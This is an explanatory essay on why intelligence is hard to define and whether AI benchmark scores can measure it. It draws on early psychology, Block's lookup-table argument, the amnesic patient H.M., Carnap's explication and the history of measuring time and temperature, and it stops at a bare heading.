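# Why intelligence is hard to define, and whether AI benchmarks can measure it

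## What do people mean by intelligence, and what is an AI benchmark?

Intelligence usually means the ability to learn, reason, understand and solve problems. Psychologists have studied it in people for more than a century, biologists look for it in animals, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) try to build it into machines. None of these fields has a definition that all its members accept. Even so, there are many intelligence tests. Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published the first useful one in France in 1905. Urbina and Dillon (2024), in *Intelligence*, call it somewhat premature, because psychologists had not yet given the concept much attention, and the limits of the tests carried over into later research on the nature of intelligence. AI developers likewise announce new systems with tables of test scores, and people read those scores as a measure of how intelligent the systems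 are, though they agree no more than psychologists do on what the word means.

### Three uses of the word

People most often use the word "intelligence" to compare one person with another. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike remarked in *Intelligence and Its Uses* (1920) that people talk freely about intelligence and rank their acquaintances by it. Someone who calls Anna more intelligent than her brother is making such a comparison, which would be meaningless if everyone were equally intelligent. Similarly, a question that every adult answers correctly is useless to test makers who want to rank people, because it doesn't show any difference between them.

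A biologist who calls crows intelligent usually means that they share a capacity with people that oysters lack, not that one crow ranks above another. A question that every adult answers correctly may be an excellent test of such a capacity. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, a set of short papers from 1921, the psychologist Colvin equated intelligence with the capacity to learn, and so granted it even to animals that learn only by trial and error. Colvin did not count the instinctive acts of ants, bees and wasps as intelligent, however well those acts suit the insects' surroundings.

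People also call single acts intelligent, such as a question at a meeting, a chess move or the decision to turn back before a storm. An act can be more or less intelligent than the person usually is. In *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, Thurstone wrote of "the intelligence of that particular moment". On Thurstone's account, a person feels an impulse, becomes aware of it and holds it back. The earlier this happens, the more courses of action remain open, and the more intelligent the behaviour. Urbina and Dillon report that the psychologist Anne Anastasi took a related view in the 1980s, treating intelligence as a quality of behaviour rather than of the individual.

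In people these uses tend to go together, since someone who keeps doing intelligent things is soon called intelligent. With machines, one use can apply without the other. A chess program can play a move that any grandmaster would call intelligent and still be unable to learn draughts, which a child can learn in an afternoon. The program's rating may be higher than any human player's, but it measures only skill at chess.

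### A century of definitions

The papers by Colvin and Thurstone come from a 1921 symposium in the *Journal of Educational Psychology*, in which fourteen leading investigators gave their views on what intelligence is and how to measure it. Lewis Terman of Stanford equated it with abstract thinking. Rudolf Pintner defined it as the ability to adapt adequately to relatively new situations in life, and Thorndike, in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, as "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or ...". Thurstone described it as a capacity to stop a half-formed instinctive reaction and rework it in imagination before acting.

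Some of these differences are only verbal, but the contributors also disagreed about substance. The German psychologist William Stern had defined intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. Terman discussed the objection that this definition doesn't indicate which adaptations are worth more than others. Colvin thought a nearly identical definition was too narrow because it overemphasized new problems. He also objected to defining intelligence simply as adaptability to the environment, because that would include instinct.

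Sixty-five years later, Robert Sternberg and Douglas Detterman asked experts the same question and collected twenty-four answers. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, see a good deal of continuity between the two symposia. Learning and adaptation remained important, and metacognition, the ability to understand and control oneself, was added. Urbina and Dillon suspect that the experts disagreed more than they had in 1921, noting that the framework for sorting the twenty-four definitions had fifty-five categories or combinations of categories. Both readings can be right, because the definitions can share a couple of themes even if no two are the same.

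Definitions of intelligence vary even more outside Western psychology. Sternberg and Kaufman report that the word for intelligence in Zimbabwe, *ngware*, means being prudent and cautious, especially with other people. Western psychologists tend to value mental speed, while people in some other cultures distrust work done very quickly. Ideas of an intelligent child also differed among parents from different ethnic groups in one American city, San Jose. The closer a group's idea was to the teachers', the better its children did at school, and the two rankings matched perfectly. Sternberg and Kaufman infer that teachers rewarded children who fitted their own conception. A match across a small number of groups is weak evidence for that cause, but it does show that the choice of definition can matter to the people being assessed.

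The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, thought the pessimism about defining the word had gone too far. They gathered some seventy definitions, about half of them from psychologists and the rest from AI researchers, dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts. Reading across the collection, they picked out three features that kept coming back:

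- Intelligence is a property of an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) that interacts with an environment.
- It has to do with the agent's success at some goal.
- It depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments.

Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, had already given reasons for the last two. An agent with no goal might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would have no observable consequences. And if intelligence involves learning, the environment must contain surprises, so skill in one fixed and familiar setting is not enough. They conclude that intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...", and they also express this definition as a mathematical formula. The definition does not mention learning or understanding, but Legg and Hutter treat both as implied, since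 an agent without them would do poorly across a wide range of environments.

The summary fits so many definitions partly because it leaves out what the experts disagreed about. In Legg and Hutter's collection, the AI researcher Marvin Minsky defines intelligence as "the ability to solve hard problems", while another AI researcher, Roger Schank, says it means "getting better over time". A program that solves very hard equations but never improves is intelligent by Minsky's definition but not by Schank's. Psychologists also disagreed about whether willpower counts. Thurstone included perseverance as a component of intelligence, whereas Cyril Burt wanted testers to rule out the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry. Thorndike doubted that intelligence was worth separating from other traits that help people succeed, and observed that a great scholar may owe some success to eye muscles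 that make reading a pastime.

However, one statement in the collection, which fifty-two experts signed in the 1990s, describes intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves, "among other things", the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly, comprehend complex ideas and learn from experience. A more recent psychology paper, *Factor structure of intelligence and divergent thinking subtests*, reports widespread but not unanimous agreement with this description among specialists. Yet Serpico's (2025) encyclopedia entry, *Intelligence*, still ranks intelligence among the most contested ideas in psychology.

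Perhaps a loose list of abilities is good enough for people. Their abilities are correlated, so, as Thorndike pointed out, a measure of one is a fair but never perfect guide to the others. Nobody can assume this of a machine. If a system reasons well but learns nothing from experience, a list that begins "among other things" doesn't determine whether it is intelligent.

### What a benchmark is

Most of the AI systems in question are language models, which are computer programs that developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train them further to follow instructions and solve problems. A language model produces an answer by predicting the next word over and over. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models.

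A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might consist of a thousand grade-school questions like this one: *A baker fills 4 trays with 12 rolls each and sells 19 of the rolls. How many rolls are left?* The answer is 29.

| Part | In this example |
|---|---|
| Ability claimed | "Mathematical reasoning" |
| Task set | The thousand questions, all of them short stories about whole numbers |
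| Scoring rule | One point if the final number is correct, whatever the working looks like |
| Conclusion drawn | "Model A reasons better than model B" |

Anyone can inspect the task set and the scoring rule, but the ability claimed and the conclusion drawn need an argument. Psychologists call the degree to which a score supports such claims construct validity. The scoring rule in the table would give full marks to a model that reached 29 through two errors that cancelled out. The task set contains no geometry or proofs, so a high total might reflect little more than skill at story problems about bakers.

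Psychologists faced the same difficulty early on. Thorndike argued that a test score is valuable because it predicts how well a person will do at other intellectual tasks, and that testers should claim only the predictions they have shown to work. A twelve-year-old boy's score on the tests of 1921 would predict his book-learning fairly accurately. It would predict less accurately how well he would think about a machine or a crop, and perhaps less accurately still how well he would understand people.

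Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, similarly argue that AI researchers treat benchmark scores as a stand-in for an intelligence that nobody has defined. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles meant to test intelligence, with their rankings on LMArena, which are based on human preferences. Models that scored higher on the puzzles did not necessarily rank higher on LMArena. This is evidence against using the puzzles to predict which models people will prefer. It is weaker evidence that the puzzles fail to measure intelligence, since people may prefer an answer for its tone or length. Dhar and colleagues would rather drop the word "intelligence" and ask how broadly and reliably a system performs.

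### Basic terms

"Mathematical reasoning" in the table is a *construct*, a property that nobody can observe directly and that people infer from behaviour. Shyness is also a construct, which an observer might infer from seeing a guest stand alone by the door. A construct is distinct from the test used to measure it, so Terman (1921), in *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, warned against defining intelligence solely as the ability to pass the tests of a given scale. Two years later, Edwin Boring did define it by the tests, remarking that intelligence is what they measure.

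*Performance* is what a system does on a test, and *competence* is the ability that the test is meant to reveal. A pupil who can subtract may misread 19 as 16 and lose the point. Another may get the point without knowing how to subtract, by copying 29 from a neighbour. A model can likewise work out the right number but lose the point for writing "twenty-nine" where the scoring software expected digits.

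*Contamination*, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in a model's training data, is a problem similar to the pupil's copying. If someone posts the baker question and its solution on a website, and a developer later trains a model on that page, the model may produce 29 from something like memory. Colvin recognized the general problem in 1921. Many intelligence tests, such as those of vocabulary or arithmetic, measure what a person has already learned, and testers infer from this how well the person learns. That inference holds only if everyone who takes the test has had a common opportunity to learn the material. Two pupils in the same class nearly meet this condition, but two language models with different training data may not, and a model and a child certainly do not.

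A benchmark can also reach *saturation*, the point at which the best systems score so high that the test no longer separates them. If five models get between 985 and 990 of the thousand questions right, the differences may be due to luck or a few badly worded questions. Systems can saturate a benchmark without having everything its makers were looking for. For example, some human intelligence tests include memory and calculation tasks, which people once regarded as hallmarks of intelligence. Legg and Hutter point out that these tasks are trivial for a computer, so they don't test its intelligence.

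A model usually takes a test with a *harness*, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. If the baker's numbers were 4,817 trays of 1,296 rolls, a model whose harness includes a calculator would have a much easier task than the same model without one. Two published scores for the same model can therefore differ, so to interpret a score, a reader needs to know both the model and the harness.

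This leaves open whether anyone can define "intelligence" well enough to settle a dispute about whether a given machine has it, and whether a benchmark score can measure what people mean by the word.

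## Can intelligence be defined by necessary and sufficient conditions?

A definition of intelligence that could settle disputes about machines would state conditions that everything intelligent meets and nothing else does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives a simple example, the traditional definition of Cockneys as all and only those people born within the sound of the Bow Bells, the bells of a London church. Being born there is necessary because nobody born elsewhere is a Cockney, and sufficient because everyone born there is one. A single counterexample refutes a definition of this kind. It could be a Cockney born elsewhere, which would show that the condition isn't necessary, or a person born there who isn't a Cockney, which would show that it isn't sufficient.

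A useful definition of intelligence must also avoid relying on words that are just as hard to define. The computer scientist Pei Wang warns in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) against defining intelligence by terms such as "mind", "thinking" or "consciousness" without defining those too. For example, defining intelligence as the capacity for thought doesn't help someone who wonders whether a machine is intelligent, because they will also wonder whether it thinks.

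Reasoning, planning and learning from experience are more promising conditions, and all three appear in the statement that fifty-two experts signed in the 1990s. Reasoning means drawing conclusions from information. Planning means working out a series of steps before taking them, and learning from experience means doing better later because of what happened earlier. The definition only has to separate things that have intelligence from things that lack it, as when a biologist compares crows with oysters, and doesn't have to rank people by how intelligent they are.

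### Six cases

One way to test these conditions is to try them on particular cases:

- **A chess program** of the traditional kind examines possible moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. It plays its thousandth game exactly as it played its first.
- **A giant lookup table** is an imaginary machine that stores a suitable reply to anything a person could say in an hour's conversation.
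- **An ant colony** has no leader, yet it often settles on the shorter of two routes to food. Ants leave a scent as they walk, the shorter route builds up scent faster, and the stronger scent attracts more ants.
- **A regression model** is a formula that a computer fits to data. Given the floor areas and prices of a thousand houses, the computer adjusts the numbers in the formula until its errors are as small as possible. The formula can then estimate the price of a house that wasn't in the data.
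- **A language model with fixed weights** is one whose developers have finished training it. The weights are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and they stay the same however many people use it.
- **H.M.** was a patient who could no longer form new conscious memories after a brain operation in 1953.

| Case | Reasons? | Plans? | Learns from experience? | Do people call it intelligent? |
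|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Yes, about chess | Yes, about chess | No | Usually not |
| Giant lookup table | In appearance | In appearance | In appearance | Usually not |
| Ant colony | No | No | A little | Disputed |
| Regression model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Language model with fixed weights | Yes, on many subjects | Yes, on many subjects | Only within a conversation | Disputed |
| H.M. | Yes | Yes, over short periods | Very little | Yes |

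Some entries in the last column are more disputed than others. Wang observes that most people don't consider a conventional program for sorting or arithmetic intelligent, and a fixed chess program is similar. Wang also accepts that collective intelligence is a meaningful idea, so an ant colony could count as intelligent. But Colvin, in the 1921 symposium, refused to call the instinctive acts of ants intelligent. The language model is disputed partly because its abilities are uneven. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a system's odd errors don't by themselves show that it lacks outstanding general intelligence, and that an excellent IQ score doesn't show that it has broad abilities. A disputed case makes a poor counterexample because a defender of the definition can take the other side of the dispute.

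### Reasoning and planning

A chess program can prove that a move wins by checking every reply and finding that each one leads to checkmate. A person who went through the same steps aloud would be reasoning and planning. The program therefore shows that neither reasoning nor planning is sufficient for intelligence. Anyone who objects that the program only calculates has to explain what reasoning has that calculation lacks, and if their answer is "understanding", that word is as vague as "intelligence".

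The ant colony may be a counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires reasoning or planning. No ant compares the two routes, and nothing in the colony works out the path in advance. But if the colony's behavior is merely a product of instinct, as Colvin would have said, the colony isn't intelligent and the counterexample fails.

There is also some human evidence about planning. *Hebb and Cattell*, a history of a theory of intelligence, describes a patient, K.M., whose IQ rose from 83 to 94 after he lost part of both frontal lobes in an operation for epilepsy. Donald Hebb and Wilder Penfield, who studied the case, suspected that the tests had missed the damage, and suggested looking instead at things like initiative and the ability to plan and organize one's affairs. So the case might show that intelligence can survive a loss of planning, or that IQ tests miss a part of intelligence.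 We can't tell which from the scores, because the answer depends on whether planning is part of intelligence.

### Learning and the case of H.M.

In *What is Intelligence?*, Alona Fyshe (2025) argues that learning is not sufficient for intelligence, even when a system also has memory and can generalize. A regression model, for instance, learns from examples and applies what it has learned to new ones, but people don't call it intelligent. According to Fyshe, it lacks the ability to take on new tasks.

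The patient H.M. is the main counterexample to the claim that learning is necessary for intelligence. The surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both of H.M.'s temporal lobes to treat severe epilepsy. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) reports an examination nineteen months later, in April 1955. H.M. gave the date as March 1953 and did not remember a conversation from just before he entered the room. He scored 67 on a memory scale where 100 is about average, but his IQ was 112, compared with 104 before the operation, and a large set of tests found no deficit in his abstract thinking or reasoning. A second patient, a doctor who had a similar operation, said he had arrived at the hospital the night before, though he had been there for six weeks. He had a memory score of 70 and an IQ of 122.

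H.M.'s IQ had risen to 118 by 1962, while his memory score was 64. Milner, Corkin and Teuber (1968), in *Further Analysis of the Hippocampal Amnesic Syndrome*, think his IQ may have risen because he was having fewer small seizures. They gave him a card-sorting test in which the examiner changes the correct rule without announcing it. H.M. switched rules easily, and his amnesia probably helped, because he quickly forgot a rule that had stopped working. K.M. kept sorting by the old rule. In 1968 H.M. could not remember who had followed John F. Kennedy as president, but he worked out that it must have been the vice-president, "because that's the law".

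H.M. had not lost all ability to learn. He could draw an accurate plan of a bungalow that he first saw after the operation and had lived in for eight years. Over three days, he also got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, though each day he had no memory of doing it before. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* adds that H.M. received spoken instructions every time, so his improvement may have depended partly on conscious knowledge that he then forgot.

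A defender of the learning condition could require only that an intelligent thing has learned at some time. H.M. meets this weaker condition because he learned a great deal before 1953, and a language model with fixed weights meets it too. This condition may be necessary, since all six cases that people readily call intelligent meet it, though something that had never learned anything might still be a counterexample. It is far from sufficient, because the regression model also meets it.

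### Combining the conditions

Requiring an intelligent thing to reason, plan and learn excludes the regression model and the traditional chess program. But the requirement fails if any one of the three is unnecessary. For example, if learning means forming lasting new memories of facts and events, the requirement wrongly excludes H.M. Requiring only at least one of the three lets in both the chess program and the regression model.

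No other way of combining reasoning, planning and learning into a definition would separate H.M. from every chess program. If H.M.'s remaining learning is too slight to count, he and the chess program both count as reasoning and planning but not learning, so any rule based only on these three abilities gives them the same label. If his slow learning does count, he has all three abilities, but so does a chess program that improves by playing against itself.

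H.M. and the chess program differ most obviously in breadth. H.M. could sort cards, follow jokes and reason about presidents, while the program can only play chess. Fyshe accordingly requires an intelligent system to adapt to new tasks, and lists memory, learning, generalization and adaptability as necessary but not sufficient. But adaptability comes in degrees. People can learn a very wide range of tasks, though not every possible one, and a chess program that also learned draughts would be slightly adaptable. Any minimum number of tasks would be arbitrary. It is also unclear whether a language model has learned a new task if it picks up the rules of an invented game in one conversation and has lost them by the next, and H.M.'s amnesia raises nearly the same question.

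### Block's lookup table

So far the conditions have been about what a system does. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that no condition on behaviour alone could be sufficient for intelligence. Block's target was a refined version of the idea behind the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its typed answers from a person's. On this version, intelligence (or at least conversational intelligence) is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks whatever. The word "capacity" allows for an intelligent person who is paralysed or pretending to be stupid. The argument goes like this:

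1. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is huge but finite.
2. In principle, a large and clever team could list every such conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. For consistency, they might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge's next remark, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
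4. The machine can reply sensibly to anything the judge types, so by the definition it is intelligent.
5. But all it does is look up replies that other people thought of. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity to reply sensibly is therefore not sufficient for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which Block supports with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius, but he is copying each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are really playing each other. Once people learn this, they stop taking the games as evidence of Jones's intelligence, and they don't feel that they have changed what "intelligence" means. Block accepts that Martians with mental machinery quite different from that of humans could be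 intelligent. He claims only that at least one kind of machinery, the lookup table, rules intelligence out.

One reply is that the table could never exist. Block considers an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains a hundred, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that a counterexample only has to be conceivable, because a definition is supposed to specify what intelligence is. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), Drew McDermott reports Copeland and Proudfoot's response that Turing was not offering a definition and needed to claim only that machines that pass his test in the actual world think.

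That response may well save the test as a source of evidence, but it gives up the idea that intelligence is simply a capacity for certain behaviour. If the table's size matters, that is because a real machine must find its replies more efficiently, which makes its good conversation evidence of what is going on inside. Block makes a similar point about a proposal that an intelligent system must reply sensibly without an explosion in the amount of searching it has to do. This requirement adds a condition on the inner process, which is what Block was arguing for.

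*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (Kang-Sin Choi, 2026) shows why a real machine needs a more compact method than a table of answers. There are infinitely many multiplication questions, so no finite table could contain all the answers, but a short set of rules can produce them. Choi admits that Block's challenge still appears to hold for conversations of limited length, where the number of questions is finite.

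McDermott instead attacks step 5. Suppose scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. Another program could work out all its replies in advance and store them in a table, much as programmers store results to make software run faster. Nobody would have thought up the replies, so a team of clever writers could not get the credit. McDermott concludes that the table might be an optimized version of an intelligent program, and that nobody can dismiss its intelligence out of hand. This weakens the comparison with a toaster. But McDermott's argument depends on the table coming from such a program, so it gives no reason to think that sensible replies would be enough for intelligence whatever their source.

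The table could also appear to follow an argument, plan a holiday or learn the rules of a game from the judge. If the three conditions (reasoning, planning and learning) are kinds of behaviour, the table meets all three, so even together they are not sufficient for intelligence. If they are inner processes, the table meets none of them, but a judge who sees only its answers can't tell.

### Why the conditions fail

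Ludwig Wittgenstein had a general explanation for failures like these. In a passage that *Family Games* quotes, he considers board games, card games, ball games and athletic games, and tells his readers to "look and see" whether they all have something in common. Many games have winners, but a child throwing a ball at a wall can't win. Wittgenstein found overlapping similarities, like the build, eye colour and walk that family members share in different combinations. Intelligent things may resemble each other in the same way. H.M. and a language model can both reason, while a crow and a child can both learn by trial and error. This explains why people can use the word "intelligence" without knowing a definition. It is less helpful with new cases. A regression model learns from examples, as a child does, but the explanation gives no way to tell which resemblances are enough.

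Philosophers make the idea more definite with *cluster concepts*. A thing falls under a cluster concept if it has enough of the typical features on a list, though no single feature is required. Suppose the list for intelligence is reasoning, planning, lasting learning, use of language and coping with unfamiliar tasks, and that three are enough. H.M. and the language model each have four, the traditional chess program has two, and the regression model has one. This rule succeeds where all 256 earlier ones failed, because it uses more features. But the threshold of three is arbitrary, and if it were two, the chess program would count as intelligent. The exact threshold matters a great deal for machines but rarely for people, because people's abilities tend to go together.

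Another explanation is that "intelligent" is partly a word of praise. Philosophers call a concept that combines evaluation with description, such as "cruel", a "thick concept", a term that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces to Bernard Williams. Devin Sanchez Curry's *Street Smarts* (2021) describes intelligence in this way. On its account, people call someone intelligent, in the everyday sense, for being better than others at the intellectual problems that whoever is judging "deems worth solving". If Curry is right, two people could agree on every fact about a chess program and still disagree about whether it is intelligent, because one of them admires good chess more. This would also help explain why ideas of intelligence differ so much between cultures. No list of purely descriptive conditions could capture a standard that varies with the person applying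 it.

George Best, a philosopher at the University of Wales, argues in Times Higher Education's *Why I ...think intelligence cannot be tested* (2002) that intelligence in general is "indeterminable" and that attempts to define it are misguided. Best's argument starts from the variety of intelligent acts. The psychologist Howard Gardner defined intelligence in terms of solving problems and making products, but Best points out that it can also take intelligence to create a problem by upsetting assumptions everyone else accepted. A new idea isn't a product, and if "product" is stretched to include ideas, it covers almost anything a person does. Best also rejects speed as a criterion, since a slow thinker may be considering the matter more carefully.

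These examples count against defining intelligence by speed or products, but variety alone doesn't make something indefinable. Bats, whales and moles are very different animals, yet zoologists have a workable definition of a mammal. Best would need to show that intelligent acts have no deeper feature in common, and a few failed definitions can't show that. Best makes an exception for sheepdogs, since an experienced shepherd could probably give clear criteria for an intelligent one. The shepherd can do so because a sheepdog has a particular job.

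### Replacing the concept

In 1950, while trying to define probability, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one for scientific use. Joseph Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, explains that on Carnap's view an explication can only be more or less satisfactory than the alternatives, not strictly right or wrong, because the original concept is too vague to have a single correct replacement.

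Carnap's example was "fish". In an older everyday sense, the word covered whales, dolphins and seals as well as trout. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept, which Carnap called *piscis*, that excludes aquatic mammals. They did so because the narrower concept let them make more true generalizations, not because they had discovered that people were using the old word incorrectly.

Wang and Chen both apply Carnap's four criteria to intelligence:

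- **Similarity.** The new concept should apply in most cases where people used the old one. Wang infers that a definition must cover an ordinary human being, must not exclude non-human intelligence from the start, and should leave out a simple sorting program. It can ignore some uses, such as advertisers' habit of calling any improved product "intelligent".
- **Exactness.** The rules for using the concept should be clear. Chen warns that a word can be clear for people and for machines separately and still mean different things in the two cases. An engineer can add more memory to a computer, but nobody can do that to a person.
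- **Fruitfulness.** The concept should help scientists to state general laws. For Wang, it should also tell researchers what they are trying to build and which features of the human mind they can leave out.
- **Simplicity.** Other things being equal, a simpler concept is easier to use.

Chen shows that a definition can do well on some criteria and still be useless. Defining intelligence as the time a person takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but it would have nothing to do with what anyone means by the word.

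The criteria also change the significance of a counterexample. Suppose a researcher defines intelligence as the ability to acquire new skills quickly. H.M. would score very low, which would refute the definition if it were meant to give necessary and sufficient conditions for the everyday concept. If it is meant as an explication, the case only makes it less similar to the everyday concept, as leaving out whales did for *piscis*, and the researcher can argue that the loss is worth it. That argument would fail for a definition that excluded most people, because it would no longer be about intelligence.

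Real definitions usually do better on one criterion and worse on another. Wang compares the final choice to a weighted sum, in which each researcher decides how much each criterion matters, and chooses "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Chen assesses six definitions, based on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, rewards, adaptation to an environment, efficient learning and prediction. Chen rates prediction highest but thinks it doesn't explain how predictions lead to useful action, and so defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. Chen hopes this can finally end the debate about how intelligent AI systems are, but that seems unlikely, since Wang started from the same four criteria and arrived at a different definition. The criteria make it easier to see what two researchers disagree about, but they don't determine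 whose definition is better.

Carnap concluded that people were using "probability" for two distinct concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and how often something happens in the long run, and that no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" might also need more than one replacement, perhaps one for ranking people and another for the capacity that crows have and oysters lack. Chen wants the word to mean the same thing whether we are comparing people, machines, or people with machines, because separate meanings would cause confusion. They might, but so could a single definition if there are really two concepts.

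### What an exact definition loses

An exact definition can exclude some cases of intelligence. If intelligence is the speed of acquiring skills, H.M.'s inference about the vice-president no longer counts. Best complains that definitions usually twist the concept so that researchers can test it, and this is a danger when the criteria reward exactness. Counting solved problems is easier than recognizing a good new question, so an exact definition is likely to favour problem-solving. Best adds that such a definition can lead people to neglect the kinds of intelligence it leaves out.

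An exact definition also removes the praise implied by the word "intelligence", at least officially. The number of skills a system acquires per hour is a neutral measurement, like its weight. But if researchers keep calling it "intelligence", most people will understand the word in its ordinary sense. People didn't think less of whales when zoologists stopped calling them fish, but a child or a machine that scores low on something called intelligence is likely to lose some respect, even if the definition leaves out much of what people admire in intelligence.

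## Is defining intelligence like defining space and time?

Perhaps intelligence doesn't need a definition. Time has no generally accepted definition either, yet physicists measure it more accurately than any other quantity. Around the year 400, St Augustine wrote that he knew what time was as long as nobody asked him, but couldn't explain it to anyone who did. George Best, in Times Higher Education, compares the difficulty of defining intelligence to Augustine's difficulty with time, and concludes that intelligence can't be tested. But since time can be measured without an agreed definition, the comparison may support the opposite conclusion, that intelligence can be tested.

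The philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) that Isaac Newton declined to define time, space, place and motion, "as being well known to all". Yet Newton's laws of motion still predict eclipses centuries ahead. If intelligence is like time, researchers should stop arguing about how to define it and build better tests.

The philosopher of physics John Norton, in *What is Time?* (2012), goes further and calls "What is time?" a pseudo-question because every answer to it is circular. Defining time as what clocks measure is circular because we can't explain how a clock differs from a teapot without mentioning time. Defining it as one of the four dimensions of spacetime has the same problem, because we would have to say which dimension is the temporal one. Norton doesn't think our ordinary knowledge of time is missing anything.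 It consists of a huge number of dull facts that an average eleven-year-old knows, such as that an hour is much longer than a minute, or how to use a clock to meet a friend at eleven.

There are fewer such facts about intelligence. People agree that a person is more intelligent than an oyster, but they disagree about whether an ant colony is intelligent at all, or whether a crow is more intelligent than a chess program. Someone who asks what intelligence is may have a real question about how to judge these cases.

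### What physicists did define

Physicists have managed without a definition of time, but they did need some narrower definitions. In 1898 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out that we can't put yesterday's hour next to today's to compare them, as we can with two sticks. To check that a clock runs evenly, we need a second clock, and then we need to check that one too.

Astronomers used the rotation of the Earth as their clock. When the Moon seemed to move slightly too fast, they decided that the tides were slowing the Earth down. They could have insisted that the Earth turns evenly and changed the laws of motion instead, but that would have made the laws more complicated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, Poincaré thought that such choices reflect an unconscious preference for simplicity, not a fact about nature.

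Albert Einstein found a similar gap in 1905. We can easily judge whether two events in the same room happen at the same time, but this doesn't define "at the same time" for events in Paris and New York. Einstein defined distant events as simultaneous if light from both reaches the point midway between them at the same moment. Since light has the same speed for everyone, this definition implies that two people moving relative to each other can disagree about which of two distant events came first without either being wrong.

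Newton's example is less encouraging than it looks. According to Chang, the physicist Percy Bridgman thought that Einstein's revolution would have been unnecessary if earlier physicists had asked how anyone could tell that distant events were simultaneous. They had applied a familiar word to distant events without noticing that it no longer had a clear meaning. People who call machines "intelligent" may be doing the same thing.

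Physicists also needed a unit. Since 1967 they have defined the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of a particular kind of radiation from caesium atoms. They chose this number to match the old second, which was based on the Earth's orbit, as closely as they could measure. The best caesium clocks would gain or lose less than a second in a hundred million years.

Physicists have exact rules for when two durations are equal, when two distant events are simultaneous and how long a second lasts, though these rules don't explain what time is. The equivalent for intelligence would be a rule for when two systems are equally intelligent, or when one improvement is as large as another. Any test provides such a rule, because systems with the same score count as equal, but the rule can be wrong, just as a bad clock can give the same reading for unequal durations.

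### How thermometers were tested before there was a theory

Temperature is a closer comparison than time, because people started with only a vague sense of hot and cold and built instruments long before they had a good theory. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each thermometer maker kept a private standard, "without any agreement or reference to one another". The complaint appears in NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name. Makers could partly solve this problem by marking every thermometer at the freezing and boiling points of water, but the readings in between still differed:

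| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C |
| 25 °C | 22 °C | 5 °C |
| 50 °C | 44 °C | 26 °C |
| 75 °C | 70 °C | 57 °C |
| 100 °C | 100 °C | 100 °C |

Finding out which liquid was right seemed to require knowing the answer already. As the NYU notes explain, Chang sets out the problem in four steps:

1. We want to measure temperature.
2. We can't observe it directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, such as the height of a liquid in a tube.
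3. The inference needs a law that relates height to temperature.
4. We can't test the law without knowing the temperature as well as the height.

The Swiss scientist Jean-André De Luc tried to escape this circle in 1772 by mixing known amounts of hot and cold water and calculating what the temperature should be. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, a mercury thermometer read 38.6 when the calculated value was 40, while an alcohol thermometer read 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. Mercury came closest, but De Luc's calculation assumed that it always takes the same amount of heat to warm water by one degree. The chemist John Dalton objected that the mixtures proved little until someone settled that point.

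In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a test for thermometers that needed hardly any theory. An object has only one temperature at a time, so if two thermometers of the same type give different readings in the same situation, at least one is wrong, and the type is unreliable. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury one made of ordinary glass read 354 °C and one made of crystal read 360.5 °C. Regnault also filled air thermometers with air at different densities, and their readings stayed within 0.3 °C of one another up to about 340 °C.

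Regnault had not proved that air expands evenly as it gets hotter. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* describes agreement of this kind as a minimal condition for treating something as a measurable quantity. Regnault was also lucky, because his test might have had no winner, or several. When he tried a different gas, its readings drifted almost 3 °C away from those of air. If thermometers filled with that gas had agreed with each other as well as air thermometers did, he could not have used the test to choose between the two gases. Physicists settled the matter later, when William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) used the theory of heat engines to define a temperature that doesn't depend on any particular substance.

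### Boring's definition

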